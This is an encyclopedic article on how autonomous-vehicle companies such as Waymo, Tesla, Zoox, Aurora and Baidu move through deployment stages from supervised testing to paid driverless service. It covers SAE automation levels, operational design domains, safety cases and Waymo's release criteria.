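# Staged deployment of autonomous vehicles, from restricted paid service to Level 5

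## Automation levels, restrictions and stages

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle with hardware and software that can do all of the driving, at least on some roads and in some conditions. The best-known kind is the robotaxi, which carries passengers around a city with nobody in the driver's seat. Others haul freight or shuttle people around a campus. Companies introduce these vehicles through staged deployment. They start in a small area with a safety driver, a trained person in the vehicle who takes over when needed. Over months or years, they remove the safety driver, admit the public, charge fares, and add districts, freeways, bad weather and more cars. A stage gate is a decision point between stages at which the company needs stated evidence or a permission before it may lift a restriction.

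Writers often number deployment stages using the SAE levels of driving automation, which makes the two easy to confuse. An SAE level describes how a person and a machine divide the driving, while a stage describes where a service runs at a given time, for whom, and with what precautions.

### The SAE levels

The levels come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, published by SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, automotive and commercial-vehicle industries. The International Organization for Standardization publishes a matching edition under the same title (ISO/SAE, 2021) and now lists it as due for revision. *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rules for services that have finished testing, still defines an autonomous vehicle as one that meets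 Level 3, 4 or 5 of the 2021 SAE text.

SAE defines "driving" as steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens on it, planning maneuvers and signaling, but not choosing the destination. At Level 0, a person does all of this. At Level 1, a system either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both, but the person must still watch the road and correct the system's mistakes. At Level 3 and above, the system does all the driving while it is switched on, and SAE calls it an automated driving system, or ADS.

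At Level 3, a person must stay ready to take over. When the automated driving system (ADS) has a fault or nears the limit of the conditions it can handle, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person takes over. Until then, the person may look away from the road but may not fall asleep. SAE's typical example is a feature that drives in slow freeway traffic. Some Level 3 systems can pull over by themselves where there is a clear shoulder, but they remain Level 3 because they cannot do so every time.

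A Level 4 ADS handles its own failures. If something breaks, it brings the vehicle to a safe stop without anyone's help, so everyone on board is a passenger, including a person in the driver's seat. It can do this only within stated limits, so a private car with a Level 4 freeway feature may still prompt its owner to take the wheel at the exit. The plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions* distinguishes prompts to drive "in order to maintain safety" from prompts to drive "in order to reach your destination". The exit prompt is of the second kind, and if the owner sleeps through it, the car parks itself.

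A Level 5 ADS can drive anywhere in its region of the world, and in all road conditions, where a typically skilled person could reasonably drive an ordinary car. It may still pull over and wait in conditions that would stop a human driver, such as a white-out, a flooded road or glare ice. Under SAE's definition, a vehicle that can handle every road in the United States is still Level 5 if only law or business reasons keep it out of Canada and Mexico. A slow shuttle that can drive only in one city center is not "fully automated", however well it drives there.

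Under SAE's rules, the manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to what it intends the finished feature to do, and SAE holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify that level. If a company intends a test car's ADS for Level 4, the car is already Level 4 with a safety driver aboard, and removing the driver does not raise the level. Because levels apply to features rather than cars, one car can have Level 2 lane-keeping for the highway and Level 4 parking. The levels do not rank features by merit or sophistication, or set an order of deployment. Airport people movers, which run on enclosed tracks, have been Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build.

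### One trip, three terms

The airport shuttle differs from the robotaxi in its operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, areas, speeds, weather and times in which an ADS is meant to work. An ODD has many conditions, and the vehicle must meet all of them at once. SAE notes that companies also set these limits for business reasons, such as expected revenue, so a narrow ODD is not always a sign of weak technology.

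Suppose a robotaxi's operational design domain (ODD) covers the streets of one city, at up to 45 miles per hour, at any hour, in dry weather or rain but not in snow. A woman orders a ride from her home to the railway station while it is raining. The company can accept the trip because both addresses are inside the area and the ODD includes rain.

A car may come to roadworks that are not on its map and that its automated driving system (ADS) cannot find a way around. The car stops and sends a request to a person in an operations center, who looks through its cameras and marks out a new path. The ADS then drives that path itself. This is called remote assistance, because the person gives information, advice or permission but never steers or brakes. In remote driving, the person operates the controls from a distance. An empty driver's seat is poor evidence of a car's automation level, because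 SAE would class an ADS as Level 3 if it relied on a remote person to take over whenever it failed.

If one of the car's computers fails, a backup computer can take over, switch on the hazard lights, steer to the curb and park. The car has then reached a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state for a trip that cannot or should not continue. Heavy snow could lead to the same result by taking the car outside its operational design domain (ODD), although a passing flurry need not. What the car can do depends on the fault and the location. SAE accepts a stop in the lane of travel where nothing better is possible, so a car in a minimal risk condition can still block a fire engine.

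### Restrictions that a company can lift separately

The ODD covers only part of what holds a service back. J3016 has no category for fares or for the size of a fleet, yet both decide how many people a mistake can reach. The DMV's rules give a fuller list. A company that already holds a California deployment permit needs a new approval before it changes the SAE level, adds a type of road or a new area, raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, drops a listed weather or road condition, adds a vehicle model, or alters its days and hours. With the restrictions that come from elsewhere, the list looks like this:

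- A safety driver may be on board or not. Operation on public roads without one is driverless operation.
- The riders may be employees, invited members of the public, people from a waiting list, or anyone. When Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, it admitted people gradually from among tens of thousands who had signed up, as Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported.
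- Rides may be free or paid. Carrying passengers or goods for payment is revenue service.
- The area and the types of road can grow separately. Another district may bring more of the same streets, whereas a freeway brings merging, high speeds and few safe places to stop.
- The top speed has its own limit, because stopping distance and the harm in a crash both rise with it.
- Weather and hours may exclude snow, fog, wet roads or night. California applicants must declare the conditions that their vehicles cannot handle reliably.
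- The fleet may be ten cars or thousands. Growth in numbers is absent from the DMV's list of changes that need approval, but the department can order a company to run fewer cars.
- The vehicle may keep its manual controls or lose them. A car without a steering wheel and pedals may not fit the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which new vehicles in the United States must meet unless the government grants an exemption.
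- The owner may be the company or a private person. A company can inspect and update its own fleet every night. For cars that it sells, the DMV requires it to educate buyers and to block the ADS until the car has the latest validated updates.

The DMV can also reverse each of these changes. It can shrink a service's ODD, fleet or hours, or again require a test driver or support staff in the vehicle, without changing anything else.

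The table follows an imagined robotaxi service through five stages. The trip to the railway station would belong to stage 4.

| Restriction | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | On board | None | None | None | None |
| Riders | Staff | Staff | Invited public | Anyone | Anyone |
| Fares | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Area and roads | One district, streets | One district, streets | One district, streets | Whole city, streets | Three cities, streets and freeways |
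| Top speed | 35 mph | 35 mph | 35 mph | 45 mph | 65 mph |
| Weather and hours | Dry, daytime | Dry, daytime | Dry, all hours | Dry or rain, all hours | Dry, rain or fog, all hours |
| Fleet | 20 | 20 | 60 | 400 | 3,000 |
| Manual controls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in new cars |
| Owner | Company | Company | Company | Company | Company |
| SAE level | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each column of this table is a stage, meaning one combination of restrictions. The technology doesn't fix the order of the changes, and a company might charge fares before it removes the safety driver. Only one entry changes between stages 1 and 2, so if the cars start to behave worse, the company knows which change to investigate. Stage 5 changes five entries at once, which saves time but makes the cause of a new problem harder to find. The points where a company needs approval may also not match the columns. In California,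 an increase from 35 to 45 miles per hour would not need approval by itself, but an increase from 45 to 65 would.

The bottom row stays the same because the service remains at Level 4 throughout. The fleet has grown 150-fold and the company has expanded from one district to three cities, but its vehicles still cannot drive in snow or take anyone to a fourth city.

### Driverless paid services in late 2026

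Waymo runs the largest driverless paid service in the United States. It had around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October 2026, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). Counts of its markets vary. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gave 13 operating areas in mid-November, and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) gave 15 metropolitan areas a day later. Ride numbers are firmer for California, where companies must report them to the state. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week, according to the regulator's data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Its cars now drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

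Waymo's service clearly shows the separate restrictions. In September, Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, relayed Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars on over 860 square kilometers in San Francisco and more than 500 cars on over 900 square kilometers in Phoenix. If those estimates are roughly right, Phoenix had a larger service area but fewer than half as many cars. In August, Waymo opened a new vehicle, the Ojai van, to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that the company was adding that area within a week in late October. On November 11, the DMV reimposed a restriction by barring Waymo from California's freeways after its cars had repeatedly driven into construction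 zones. Waymo also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but continued service on ordinary streets.

Paid service is not yet profitable. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reported that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, though these figures also cover other ventures.

Like Waymo in the United States, Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide in China had begun to charge for rides without a safety driver by the end of 2025. Tesla started paid rides in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the car. Amazon's Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas that September, with free rides in a vehicle with no steering wheel.

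None of these companies operates at Level 5. Each offers paid or free trips only inside areas it has chosen and prepared, and in California a company must certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside their declared ODD. Waymo, for example, serves both Phoenix and Los Angeles but does not offer trips between them, a drive that a competent person can make in an evening.

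## How companies order the stages

Every company that now runs cars or trucks without a driver first tested with a safety driver. The companies differ in what they let the public do at that stage. Waymo and Tesla charged fares under supervision. Zoox carried its first public passengers with no staff in the vehicle and charged them nothing, because its federal permission did not yet cover fares. Aurora hauls freight, so its customers are shippers and trucking firms. The table gives the main dates.

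| Company | First outside customers | First fares | First customers with no supervisor on board | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | April 2017 | December 2018 | Late 2019 | About 4,000 (October 2026) |
| Tesla | June 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 | More than 1,300 (December 2026) |
| Zoox | September 2025 | Allowed from July 2026 | September 2025 | 105 (July 2026) |
| Aurora | 2021 | 2021 | April 2025, reversed in May | One carrier has agreed to buy 500 |
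| Baidu | 2020 | 2021 | August 2022 | More than 1,000 (2025) |

### Waymo

Waymo began in 2009 as a project inside Google and spent its first eight years on testing. Its staff still start in a new place by driving the streets manually to build a detailed map. They then let the ADS drive with a safety driver at the wheel. In April 2017, the company invited residents of the Phoenix suburbs to ride free in cars with safety drivers. That autumn, it removed the safety driver from a few cars in one suburb, Chandler, with its own employees as passengers. The two programs ran side by side for about two years, until Waymo began sending driverless cars to invited riders in late 2019. It opened the driverless service to anyone in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020.

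Waymo began charging fares in December 2018, partway through this sequence, with a safety driver on board. TTNews' *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Drivers Start in Austin* (2026), a Bloomberg report, dates Waymo's driverless rides in Phoenix from late 2018, but that is when the paid service opened. Most of its passengers rode with a safety driver for well over a year after that.

Waymo had good reason to give its first driverless rides to employees, who knew the system, could describe faults precisely and had agreed to the risk, although other people on the road had not. Meanwhile, Waymo learned from invited riders where passengers want to stop and what confuses them, with a safety driver on board to guard against crashes. This approach was slow, and Waymo paid wages for years while earning little revenue. It took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and about one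 more to drive the next 10 million, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. By August 2026, Waymo had passed 200 million.

Later cities go faster because Waymo repeats the sequence with a system that has already driven alone elsewhere. San Francisco took almost three years, from the first invited riders in August 2021 to an open service in June 2024. In Denver, Waymo announced its first test cars in September 2025 and began admitting the public a year later. It still starts with a small fleet in each new city. Herger relayed Bloomberg estimates of just over 50 cars each in Orlando and Houston and a few dozen in Denver, compared with more than 900 in Los Angeles. Waymo is at earlier stages in other places. Walford (2026), in the November edition of *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reported road tests in Philadelphia and a plan to start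 validation in Japan in 2027 with a Toyota-built car.

Waymo's driverless miles in Phoenix are direct evidence about a driverless car in Denver, because no human on board affected the result in either city. They provide little evidence about driving in Denver's snow. The sequence can also run backward, as it did with California's freeway ban.

### Tesla

Tesla's first stage puts Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, in its customers' cars as a Level 2 system that the owner must supervise. 苏 (2026) reported for Tencent, in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, that FSD had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September 2026. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states in a footnote to the product's name that it "does not make the vehicle autonomous".

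This is the cheapest stage any company has found, because customers buy the vehicles, pay for the software and supervise it without wages. They also drive on far more kinds of road than a test fleet could visit, and they carry much of the risk, since the person is still the driver at Level 2.

These miles are weak evidence of how safely a car drives with nobody in it. When an owner prevents a crash by taking over, the trip still adds to the total. Fortune (2025) cited tracker data showing that drivers using the mid-2025 version of FSD made critical disengagements (takeovers for safety) about every 340 miles. At that rate, a dozen taxis each covering 100 miles a day would together need three or four such takeovers a day. The figure is rough, and Tesla's taxis probably ran a newer version.

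Comparing such rates over time is also risky. *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* (Hurd, 2026) reports that a recent build of FSD keeps trying to recover from errors that would previously have made it hand over control immediately. That may be a real improvement, but it lowers the count of disengagements even if the number of errors stays the same.

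Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Y cars, a hand-picked group of riders and a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat. Tesla has since changed where the employee sits several times. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where Tesla started a month later, the employee sits behind the wheel (Levin, 2026, *Elon Musk Promised Self-Driving Cars For Years*). In September 2025, Tesla also moved its Austin employees behind the wheel for trips that used highways.

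On January 22, 2026, Tesla gave its first public rides with no employee in the car, in what its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, called "a few" vehicles. A rider then posted a video of two of these taxis, each with a black Tesla close behind. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, and Hurd both took the video to mean that Tesla had moved the safety monitors into the cars behind. The video does not show whether the people in those cars could stop the taxi or only watch it. Because Tesla was sending a second car and crew, those January rides were poor evidence that the service could run without them.

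Most of what outsiders learned over the next months also came from riders, reporters and public trackers:

- David Moss, a Tesla enthusiast, wrote in January that he had gone through 58 robotaxis before he got one without a monitor.
- In February, Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ status check* found about 42 cars in Austin, with a car available less than 20 percent of the time. Unsupervised rides had vanished from the tracker.
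- A Reuters reporter who checked the Austin service eight times a day for three weeks in April found no car 27 percent of the time, according to the Star-Telegram (2026).
- In June, a Bloomberg reporter still met a monitor on three of ten Austin rides, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026).

The size of Tesla's fleet became public in May, and only because of new rules in Texas. In June Tesla had 59 cars across Austin, Dallas and Houston, while Waymo had more than 600 vehicles registered in the state. By then Tesla had reported 17 incidents to the federal road safety agency. Insurance Journal noted that in two of them a remote employee had crashed the car at low speed.

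Tesla then expanded faster. It had started unmonitored rides in Dallas and Houston in April, according to its *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), and it added Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July. Its Cybercab, which has two doors and no steering wheel or pedals, carried employees around the Texas factory campus in July and paying passengers in Austin from September 3. IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026) counted Fort Worth, where service began on November 2, as the seventh city without onboard monitors. Kothari cited a crowd-sourced count of more than 1,300 vehicles in December, over 20 times the size of the June fleet.

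Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles in late July and more than a million on September 3 (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). The total was close to 2 million by the end of September. On December 2 Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles without specifying whether they included supervised trips. A fivefold rise in two months is conceivable for a fleet growing this fast, but nobody outside Tesla can yet tell whether the two totals count the same kind of miles.

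Electrek granted that mixing a few unmonitored cars into a supervised fleet resembles what Waymo did. Using only a few cars limits the harm while the company learns. But Electrek objected to the timing, because Tesla had already reported nine crashes in Austin in six months. The monitors had presumably prevented others, so the crash rate without them could be worse. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, argued in June that such a small fleet showed a lack of confidence in the technology. The fleet's growth since then has made his point about size outdated, but it doesn't resolve Electrek's concern about crashes.

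Staffing is also in dispute. Javier Medrano, a former operations manager in Tesla's testing program, alleges severe understaffing in a wrongful-termination suit in Houston, Walford (2026) reported in the August edition of *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*.

Tesla has not advanced to a new stage in California. Its *Q2 2026 Update* lists the Bay Area among seven metropolitan areas where Robotaxi is "live", but gives its status there as "Safety Driver". In November 2025 a Tesla lawyer told the state's regulator that the software used there was "not designed to operate without the presence and monitoring of a human driver". By June 2026 the company had not taken the steps needed to offer a driverless service in the state.

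### Zoox

Zoox chose its vehicle design first, a robotaxi that drives in either direction and seats four passengers face to face. The robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals for a safety driver to use, so Zoox tests its ADS under supervision in converted Toyota SUVs. Zoox then has to show that the test results still apply without a safety driver and in a vehicle that brakes and turns differently from the SUVs. From February 2023, it reduced the uncertainty about the change of vehicle by carrying employees in the robotaxi on a short public route between its own buildings in California.

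Zoox offered free public rides in Las Vegas first, then extended them to San Francisco in November 2025. An August 2025 exemption allowed demonstrations and free rides but no fares (Tolomia, 2026, *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels*). On July 30, 2026, a new exemption allowed fares and up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Zoox planned to begin charging in Las Vegas that August, but it still needed two state permits before it could charge in California.

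With this order, Zoox avoids the later step of showing that its system works in a car without controls. Tesla had to do that after launching in a car with controls, and Waymo would have to do the same. But Zoox has to wait a long time for revenue, and it cannot put a driver back in a vehicle with nothing to steer, whereas Tesla can return a monitor to a seat within a day. When a Zoox robotaxi failed to detect heavy smoke and drove into an active fire scene in Las Vegas in June 2026, the company had to fix the problem in software. It recalled the software on its whole fleet, which had 105 vehicles on public roads according to TTNews' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*.

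### Aurora and other truck developers

Aurora adds freight routes one at a time. From 2021, it hauled paid loads between Dallas and Houston with safety drivers, and in April 2025 it sent a truck down the same freeway with nobody at the wheel. It added night driving that July and a route to El Paso in the autumn.

The first reversal came after less than three weeks, when Paccar, which made the truck, asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora moved an observer, who had been riding in the back on some trips, to the driver's seat, and maintained that the observer would not drive. No regulator had asked for the change, but Aurora still needed its supplier's agreement for a stage it thought it had already reached.

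Aurora had promised to run trucks from another maker, International, without the observer. It began rolling those trucks out in July 2026, with cheaper hardware designed to last a million miles, Lockridge (2026) reported in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*. The engineering company Roush fits out the trucks and aims to reach a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Aurora's record is still short for that plan, at 440,000 autonomous miles by June, according to Paxton (2026) in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*. Paxton also reported that the carrier Hirschbach had agreed to buy 500 trucks.

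Running trucks on a single route appeals to developers because engineers can study every merge and bridge in advance, the trucks pass the same places daily, and carriers pay from the start. The trucks carry no passengers, but they can weigh 80,000 pounds and need far more room to stop than cars do, which puts people in nearby cars at risk. Supervised trips prepare a company fairly well for routine driverless trips on the same freeway but poorly for breakdowns. When a tire bursts on a supervised trip, the safety driver gets out, places warning triangles and talks to the police. Without that driver, the company needs a new procedure for each of those jobs, and supervised trips have not tested those procedures.

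Kodiak, a rival, first used driverless trucks to carry sand on private roads in the Texas oilfields, where there is little other traffic, and is now moving to highways. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company put its safety case for long-haul driving at 93 percent complete, with a launch due by the end of the year. A safety case is a structured argument that the trucks are acceptably safe. The percentage measures progress through the company's own list of work, not the probability that the trucks are safe, and the last items may be the hardest.

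A company with a record in one state still has to go through the early stages in another. In August 2026, Aurora and Kodiak received California's first permits to test autonomous trucks (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The state issued them days after the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, sued to have the rules repealed.

### Baidu

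Chinese cities set the stages for Apollo Go, the robotaxi service run by the Chinese internet company Baidu. Beijing moved the supervisor from behind the wheel to the front passenger seat in April 2022 and to the back seat later that year, then removed the supervisor from the car in 2023. Each move reduced the supervisor's power to intervene, so Baidu and the city could see whether that power was still needed. Tesla's monitors also changed seats, but Beijing tied each position to a permit that outsiders could look up.

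In August 2022, Wuhan and Chongqing let Baidu charge for rides with no company staff on board, but limited the service to five cars in each city, in daytime, within 13 square kilometers of Wuhan and 30 of Chongqing. Starting small let Baidu collect fares and evidence from unsupervised driving early, while exposing only ten cars to a mistake.

In London, Baidu has gone back to the first stage, trials with a safety operator. Walford reported that these started in the borough of Brent in July 2026, and that Baidu and its partner Freenow, a Lyft subsidiary, aim for driverless tests in 2027. They plan to have tens of vehicles within 24 months, a modest start compared with the thousands of cars across Europe that Baidu and Lyft had spoken of in August 2025 for the years after a 2026 launch. The price of the car is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Baidu builds it for about $37,000. Years of trips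 in Wuhan are limited evidence for London, where traffic drives on the left and Baidu faces a new licensing authority.

### Promised and actual dates

Tesla and Aurora have both announced dates that outsiders can check.

| Promise | Promised for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla: cars in Austin with no one in them | June 2025 | A few cars in January 2026 |
| Tesla: 500 cars in Austin | End of 2025 | About 30 |
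| Tesla: 1,000 cars in the Bay Area | End of 2025 | About 130, all with human drivers |
| Tesla: service in 8 to 10 metropolitan areas | End of 2025 | Two, one of them with human drivers |
| Aurora: driverless freight service | End of 2023, then end of 2024 | April 2025, with an observer back in front in May |

IBTimes UK's *From 1,500 Cars to Just 30* gives the year-end targets and counts for Tesla's fleet. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, kept revising the targets. In October 2025 he still expected 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, and in November he cut that to about 60, as Electrek recounted. Even that forecast, made weeks ahead, was twice the actual number. Musk has blamed regulators for the slow rollout, but Texas had few rules to delay him. In April 2026 he gave a more technical explanation, saying the cars were so cautious that they got stuck, for instance at railroad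 crossings or in endless loops around construction.

Aurora's delay was shorter, and its target was easier to verify because it depended only on whether someone was at the wheel when a truck left the terminal. Aurora removed the driver in April 2025 but had put someone back in the driver's seat by May.

Waymo, the most cautious of these companies, has also missed its target dates. In November 2017 it expected to invite the public into its driverless cars within a few months, but this took about two years. In 2018 it announced plans to add up to 20,000 Jaguar cars to its service by about 2022. In October 2026 its whole fleet was still about a fifth of that size. That month, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relayed a report that the company wanted 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027.

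## Deciding to remove the safety driver

Before a vehicle drives without a safety driver, the company's executives must decide that it is ready, and a regulator may then have to grant a permit. The executives have to predict how the ADS will drive on its own, based on trips where a person was there to catch its mistakes. Serious crashes are too rare for test miles alone to support that prediction, so companies add simulation, track tests and engineering analysis, and organize the results in a safety case. The executives must also decide how much risk is acceptable, since testing cannot eliminate it.

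### From claim to evidence

A safety case begins with a claim, for example that a truck is acceptably safe without a driver on one freeway. In the argument, the developer divides this claim into smaller ones and explains why, together, they support it. The smallest claims rest on evidence such as test results, design documents and training records. Nuclear, aviation and rail companies already used safety cases, and California now requires developers to submit one.

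*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) explains how Waymo writes its claims, using its collision avoidance tests as the example. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty et al., 2022) describes the tests. For example, another driver might run a red light at high speed and cross the robotaxi's path. Waymo simulates what its ADS would do, and then what a good human driver would do in the same position. A computer model called NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict) represents the human driver, who is sober and already looking at the danger. The table shows, in simplified form, how the claim based on this comparison breaks down to its evidence.

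| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Doing at least as well as NIEON in each group of scenarios is a suitable test of how the ADS will avoid collisions with no driver on board |
| Subclaim: the test is reasonable | People expect a driver to be sober and attentive |
| Evidence | In reconstructions of fatal crashes, NIEON prevented 84 percent of the serious injury risk when it replaced the driver who had to react |
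| Subclaim: the ADS passes, and the results are credible | The scenarios represent the ODD, and the simulator is realistic |
| Evidence | Scores for each group; scenarios from human crashes and near misses, Waymo's test drives and expert knowledge; track runs that check the simulator |
| Limitations | The tests cover only conflicts that others start, with the ADS in working order, and give no crash rate |
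| Counter-argument | A single score for all scenarios would be simpler, but could hide poor results in one type of crash |

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has warned that people who write a safety case tend to collect evidence in its favor. Waymo added the last two rows to the usual format to answer this criticism. Safety specialists who did not develop the tests write the case, the owners of the tests check it for accuracy, and another reviewer looks for bias. These precautions are sensible, but everyone involved works for Waymo.

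In 2024 Aurora hired TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, to do part of this checking by auditing its safety management. According to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), the auditors found the safety management system effective. They examined how the company handles training, safety concerns and decisions about risk, not whether its trucks drive well enough to operate without safety drivers.

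### What the standards contribute

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. If a steering computer could fail at 65 miles per hour, for example, engineers rate the danger and may add a backup. ISO 21448 covers a vehicle that works as designed but is still unsafe because the design does not account for something on the road.

Aurora uses ISO 21448 to sort situations by whether its engineers know of them and whether the truck can handle them. A disabled vehicle on the shoulder is known and safe. An icy road is known and unsafe, so Aurora keeps its trucks off icy roads. Aurora's example of an unknown but safe situation is a helicopter landing on the freeway, which engineers might never have planned for but the truck could probably steer around. Dangers that nobody has thought of are the hardest to deal with. For instance, a developer who had never considered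 that trucks haul windmill blades might build an ADS that misjudges where such a load ends. Engineers look for these gaps through brainstorming, simulation and test drives, then improve the ADS or restrict its use, but they can never show that they have found every gap.

UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories published in 2020, covers the safety case as a whole. The other two standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, can supply evidence for it. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes those two as insufficient by themselves for Levels 3 to 5, and presents UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083 as the remedy. But UL 4600 is used to assess the quality of the argument. "We're not standardizing the product," Philip Koopman, an engineer who worked on it, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. UL says the standard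 has no pass/fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk. A company that follows all three standards must therefore still choose its own threshold for removing the safety driver.

### What each kind of test can show

Simulation lets engineers repeat a dangerous event thousands of times with different speeds, distances and lane positions. It is also faster than track testing, which could not produce collision avoidance results within several weeks of choosing a software version, as Waymo wants. But a simulation contains only the situations that people put into it, and the simulated sensors and road users behave as their programmers expect.

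The way engineers describe a scenario can also affect the result. To simulate a car cutting in, they might reduce the maneuver to a gap and two speeds. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compared scenarios recorded in real traffic with simplified versions of them, using the three scenario types in UN Regulation 157, an international rule for automated lane keeping. Simplifying the scenarios affected how well simulated drivers performed, and the effect depended on the scenario type, the driver model and the test criteria. A pass rate therefore means little unless the company also explains how it built the scenarios.

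When a safety driver takes over, the drive no longer shows what the vehicle would have done alone. Aurora's engineers can estimate this later by running the recording through the software, which helps them distinguish takeovers that prevented a crash from those that prevented nothing. But the other vehicles in the replay only repeat their recorded movements. If the simulated truck brakes earlier than the real one did, the car behind it cannot respond unless engineers replace it with a model, and then the result depends on the model.

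Aurora also recreated fatal crashes that involved human-driven heavy trucks on its Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. In 29 of them, its ADS could have been driving the truck that started the crash, and it prevented all 29 in simulation. This is useful evidence about crashes caused by human errors such as inattention, but it cannot identify crashes that only an ADS would cause, because records of human driving do not include them.

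On a closed track, Aurora can use dummies or other targets to simulate a person lying in the lane, an event too rare and dangerous to wait for on a freeway. Track tests also show whether the simulator accurately predicts braking and sensor performance. But they take time to set up, and the other participants follow a plan, so Aurora can only learn how strangers react to a merging truck on public roads. Even there, a safety driver can intervene during the most informative moments.

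### Waymo's twelve release criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria that Waymo uses before it deploys a new version of its ADS without a safety driver. The journal version (Favarò, 2026) keeps all twelve.

1. System safety: engineers list hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse. They rate each cause by its probability and worst plausible harm, and reduce those above a set risk target.
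2. Cybersecurity: specialists assess how hard it would be to attack the service and how much damage could follow.
3. Verification and validation: every safety requirement has a measurable test. For each one that has not passed, staff assess the remaining risk and track anything above "very low".
4. Collision avoidance testing: the ADS must reach a minimum score against NIEON in each group of scenarios, with separate groups for conflicts with vehicles and with people outside them.
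5. Predicted collision risk: Waymo estimates collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares them with human rates adjusted for similar driving. The estimate includes simulations of how near misses might have ended.
6. Impeded progress: this covers improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars, with particular attention to places near high-speed roads.
7. Rules of the road: engineers turn traffic laws into testable requirements, then measure how often the ADS breaks the most important ones.
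8. Vulnerable road users: reviewers bring together everything the other tests show about pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, and judge the overall performance.
9. High-severity assessment: Waymo checks how well it has covered foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury, how often it still discovers new ones, and how the ADS performs in them.
10. Conservative severity estimates: staff rate each serious software bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause, even if it has caused none, and must decide what to do about every bug in scope.
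11. Risk management: any risk that remains above "very low" after mitigation needs individual approval and a deadline for resolving it.
12. Field safety: the company must be able to spot new dangers after launch and suspend all or part of the service.

Some of these criteria measure how the car drives, while others measure whether people have finished the work intended to keep it safe. Waymo also reviews whether its operations and incident teams can support the release, because even a car that drives well can get stranded and need someone to reach it.

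An expert is responsible for each method and reports on the release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board approves the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower them after the results are known. It can limit a release by capping the fleet's mileage, dividing the miles among cities, excluding a condition such as dense fog, or sending the software to a few cars first.

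None of the twelve criteria has formal priority over the others. Favarò and colleagues wrote in 2023 that missing a target "will delay the approval process". The 2025 paper adds that one failing indicator seldom makes the overall risk unreasonable, though single events have blocked entire deployments. The board can therefore stop a release with good scores because of one alarming incident. It may also be able to approve a release with a weak score, but outsiders cannot tell how weak a score it would accept.

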